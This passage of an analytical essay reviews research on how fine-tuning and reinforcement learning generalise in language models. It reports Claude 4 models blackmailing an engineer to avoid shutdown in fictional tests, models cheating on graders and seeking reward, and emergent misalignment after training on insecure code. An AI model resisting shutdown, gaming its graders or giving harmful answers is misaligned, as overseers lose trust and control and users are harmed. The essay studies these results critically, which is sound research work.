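The closest evidence concerns simplicity. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) gave transformers sequences that either a simple or a more complex type of process could have produced. The transformers consistently favoured the simplest sufficient explanation, and GPT-4 showed a similar preference with logical rules.

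A Bayesian can get this preference without a special penalty for complexity. Suppose she sees ten green stones in a row. If each stone has the same unknown chance of being green, and all chances are equally likely, the probability of this run is 1/11. If the chance can depend on the previous stone's colour, and the first stone is equally likely to be either colour, the probability is 1/20. The more flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over more kinds of sequence, so less of it falls on this one.

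But simplicity depends on the description, as it did for the perceptron when a grue detector replaced its green input. Suppose a prompt describes each stone by two digits. The first stands for either green or grue, and the second shows whether someone observed the stone before the set time. If all the examples were observed before then, they look the same under either meaning of the first digit. A model that follows the first digit will therefore make opposite predictions about the same late stone, depending on whether that digit stands for green or grue.

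If the prompt used the word "green" instead of digits, the model could draw on what people have written about green things, and would probably project green. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) predicts that prompts work better when they resemble natural text, although a strong enough model can override such preferences. Such a preference would resemble Goodman's entrenchment, and would not be evidence that the model favours fundamental properties.

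## Insecure code: what a model generalises from narrow training

Developers fine-tune a language model on examples to change its behaviour beyond a single conversation. Any set of examples fits more than one rule for how to behave. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws. The examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "act harmfully in general", and the models' later behaviour partly matched the second rule.

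### Harmful answers from flawed code

Researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the models about other subjects. The answers included advising a bored user to try taking random expired medications and naming Hitler as a favourite historical figure, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts. On a set of selected questions, GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, up from none before the fine-tuning. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that hardly any of the experts surveyed before publication had predicted it.

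Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user had requested it, for instance to teach a cybersecurity class. So the change depends on both the flaws in the code and what the code suggests about whoever supplied it.

A Bayesian could explain the result of this control. Suppose she starts 99.99% sure that an assistant is helpful rather than harmful. She thinks a helpful assistant would slip in an unannounced flaw 1% of the time and a harmful one 50% of the time. Each such flaw multiplies the odds of "harmful" by 50, so after three of them those odds are about 12 to 1. If the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the flaws wouldn't change her odds.

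But a third hypothesis is that the assistant is harmful when it writes code and helpful otherwise. This narrow hypothesis predicts the flawed code as well as "harmful in general" does, and like grue, it combines two behaviours with a boundary between them. "Harmful in general" is the uniform hypothesis, but here it is also the one developers would least like a model to follow.

### Forcing a model to learn the narrow rule

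In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why models don't learn only the narrow rule. They trained models on bad medical advice instead of insecure code. After 6,000 examples, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones.

The model still became generally misaligned when five in six training examples gave good advice on other subjects. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with conditionalisation. The good examples contradict "give harmful advice about everything" and fit "give harmful advice about medicine", so a Bayesian who gave the narrow rule any reasonable prior would soon have adopted it.

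The researchers did produce a narrow model by penalising differences, during training, between the original and fine-tuned models' next-word probabilities on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but no harmful answers to the general questions. The network can therefore represent the narrow rule, which leaves open why ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

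They compared the two solutions in two ways. *Efficiency* means achieving a low loss with a small change to the network. They multiplied the fine-tuned weights by various factors and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The general solution had the lower loss even when both were at their best size, and its best size was typically smaller. *Stability* means that the loss stays low when someone disturbs the weights. They replaced the fine-tuned weights x with

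x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models turned into general ones.

Some of this follows from the method. A model trained with a penalty will usually fit the medical data less well than one trained without it, so the fit has room to improve once the penalty is removed.

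The size of the change is more interesting because it measures the distance from the original chat model. If we give the weights a bell-curve prior centred on that model, with a standard deviation of 1, a change of size 2 has about 12 times the probability density of a change of size 3. A solution that tolerates noise also occupies a larger region of weights, which would raise its probability further on the Bayesian readings of training. Efficiency and stability might therefore both reflect an implicit prior. But the general solution also fits the medical data better, and fit to the evidence is separate from prior probability. The experiment doesn't show how much the prior and the fit each contribute.

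It is also unclear why the general solution fits better, since a perfect narrow rule would do just as well on medical questions. One of the researchers suggested in a comment that the narrow model sometimes fails to detect that a question is medical. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 (the negative logarithm of 0.5). The narrow model gives bad answers a probability of 0.6 when it detects the subject, but only 0.01 in the 5% of cases when it doesn't. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.72, because the loss is very large for the few answers given a probability of 0.01. The researcher offered this explanation only as a possibility, and another commenter doubted that a language model would make this mistake often.

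### Whether harmful character is a real cause

A model can better predict its pretraining text by inferring who wrote it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a test in which Llama 3.1 405B identified a journalist from 143 words of an article it had never seen. An author is a real common cause, since the same person chose the words at the start and end of an article.

Some of Betley's co-authors found a similar effect with a harmless subject. They trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit, and it began to express nineteenth-century opinions, including that a woman's proper place is in the home. The common cause is easy to identify here, because most people who wrote "Brown Titlark" presumably lived in the nineteenth century and shared many of its opinions.

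Harmful character is a less convincing cause. Most people who write insecure code are careless or in a hurry, and hardly any of them admire Hitler. "Harmful" may be like "jade", a single label for things with different origins. If so, we can infer little about one kind of harm from evidence about another. Fiction writers, however, often give a villain many vices at once. If models learned from villains that vices go together, then harmful character is a real cause of some texts but a poor basis for judging programmers.

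The bad medical advice had a simpler cause. GPT-4o wrote all of it under the same instruction, which asked for subtle misalignment that was narrow and plausible. One commenter found the broad generalisation unsurprising for this reason. A model that generalises to "misaligned assistant" has recovered part of that instruction but missed the requirement to keep the misalignment narrow.

Researchers have also looked inside the networks. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites one study that found an "evil persona" feature strongly active in misaligned models, and another that reduced the misalignment by acting on similar internal representations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. These findings suggest that fine-tuning strengthens something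 the network already contains, but they don't show that it corresponds to a single cause in the training text. A network might represent cruelty, fraud and carelessness together just because this is an efficient way to store them.

A better test is to vary what the model trains on before fine-tuning. Chloe Li and colleagues did this in an experiment that The Decoder describes in *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. They trained one model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and an identical model on documents that attributed the same preferences to affordability. They then fine-tuned both models on those preferences, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. Afterwards, the first model took pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

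The fine-tuning data were the same, so the difference must have come from the earlier documents. This is good evidence that a model's starting point affects which pattern it extends, as a Bayesian's prior would. The documents also had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together. This suggests the models had learned more than which words tend to occur together, though the link could still be made up, as it was here.

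Harmfulness is probably best described as a convenient feature. Pretraining seems to make it easy to extract, and it predicts the fine-tuning data well. It isn't a surface feature of the code, because recognising a security flaw takes some understanding of what the code does, but it isn't a fundamental property like charge or mass either. A convenient feature can also track a real cause, as the names of the birds did.

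### Good behaviour that doesn't spread

Anthropic has had the opposite problem, where training generalised too little. In tests using fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant that faced similar dilemmas and never misbehaved. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

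The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. It consisted of conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like data. The model trained on it also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

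One possible reason is that a bare refusal is weak evidence about character. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so most of the first transcripts probably showed behaviour that was already likely. An assistant might also decline to blackmail because it is busy with another task. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits fewer hypotheses about the assistant. The undisclosed flaws in Betley's data were likewise hard to explain if the assistant was helpful, which may be why they had such a large effect.

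Kutasov and colleagues explain the original blackmail as a return to the "pretraining prior". Almost all of the earlier safety training was ordinary chat, without the software tools available in the test. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model continued the scenario as science fiction would. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories of AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

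"Prior" here means little more than the behaviour expected from pretraining. The result fits the idea that the starting point matters, but it is weaker evidence than the cheese experiment because training on stories about well-behaved AIs is itself a kind of training in good behaviour, whereas both sets of cheese documents explained the same preferences.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had broader success when they rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations, which made up a small share of its training. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial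 trait" training make AI models*. Good behaviour can also spread from narrow training, as training on conversations about health alone improved results on tests of deception and of cheating for reward.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

OpenAI's experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this can spread traits that nobody rewards. For any trait that can be read off the answers, they derive an equation that the biologist George Price introduced to describe natural selection:

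change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, ω is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance. The covariance is positive when high values of one go with high values of the other. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and one training step makes these 1.2 times as probable and the others 0.8 times as probable. The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%, whether or not the grader considers flattery. If no answers flatter the user, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

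Bayesian conditionalisation has the same form, with hypotheses in place of answers. Its factor depends on how well a hypothesis predicted the evidence, while in reinforcement learning the factor depends on the rewards and on how each update alters the network. The equation holds for almost any training, so we can't use it to predict which traits will have an advantage.

In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues gave a small Qwen model arithmetic questions with suggested answers, and rewarded it only for being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion as well.

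The variety of training tasks affects which traits have an advantage. Suppose a model can earn reward either by a separate trick for each type of task or by one strategy that works on all of them, such as working out what the grader wants. The general strategy starts out 1,000 times less probable than each trick, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever works in that round. After 20 rounds on one type of task, the trick and the general strategy have both doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 1,000 times more probable. If the 20 rounds are split equally between two types of task, each trick doubles only 10 times, and the general strategy becomes about as probable as each trick. With four types, each trick doubles five times, and the general strategy ends up about 33 times as probable as each trick.

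*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however improbable it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a general framework for measuring such pressures. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

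This reasoning separates the prior from optimisation more clearly than the fine-tuning experiments do. The strategy's low starting probability acts as a prior, and optimisation produces the doublings, so a trait that is common after training may have been very improbable beforehand. The reasoning also applies to good strategies. When Kutasov and colleagues added unnecessary tools and more varied instructions to their safety training, behaviour on the fictional dilemmas improved faster.

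The evidence on reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this on a smaller scale with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect.

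Bad behaviour can also stay confined to one kind of situation. Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten reports that this model cheated on other graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. However, it would help with harmful requests if the researchers told it that its answer would be graded and let it see the grader.

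So the model had learned a conditional rule of the kind that Soligo and colleagues could get only with a penalty or a handful of examples. Astral Codex Ten suggests that passing a test may have been an innocent explanation for the cheating, as the cybersecurity class was for the insecure code. But the two studies used different models, data and training methods, and any of these differences could explain why the cheating didn't spread further.
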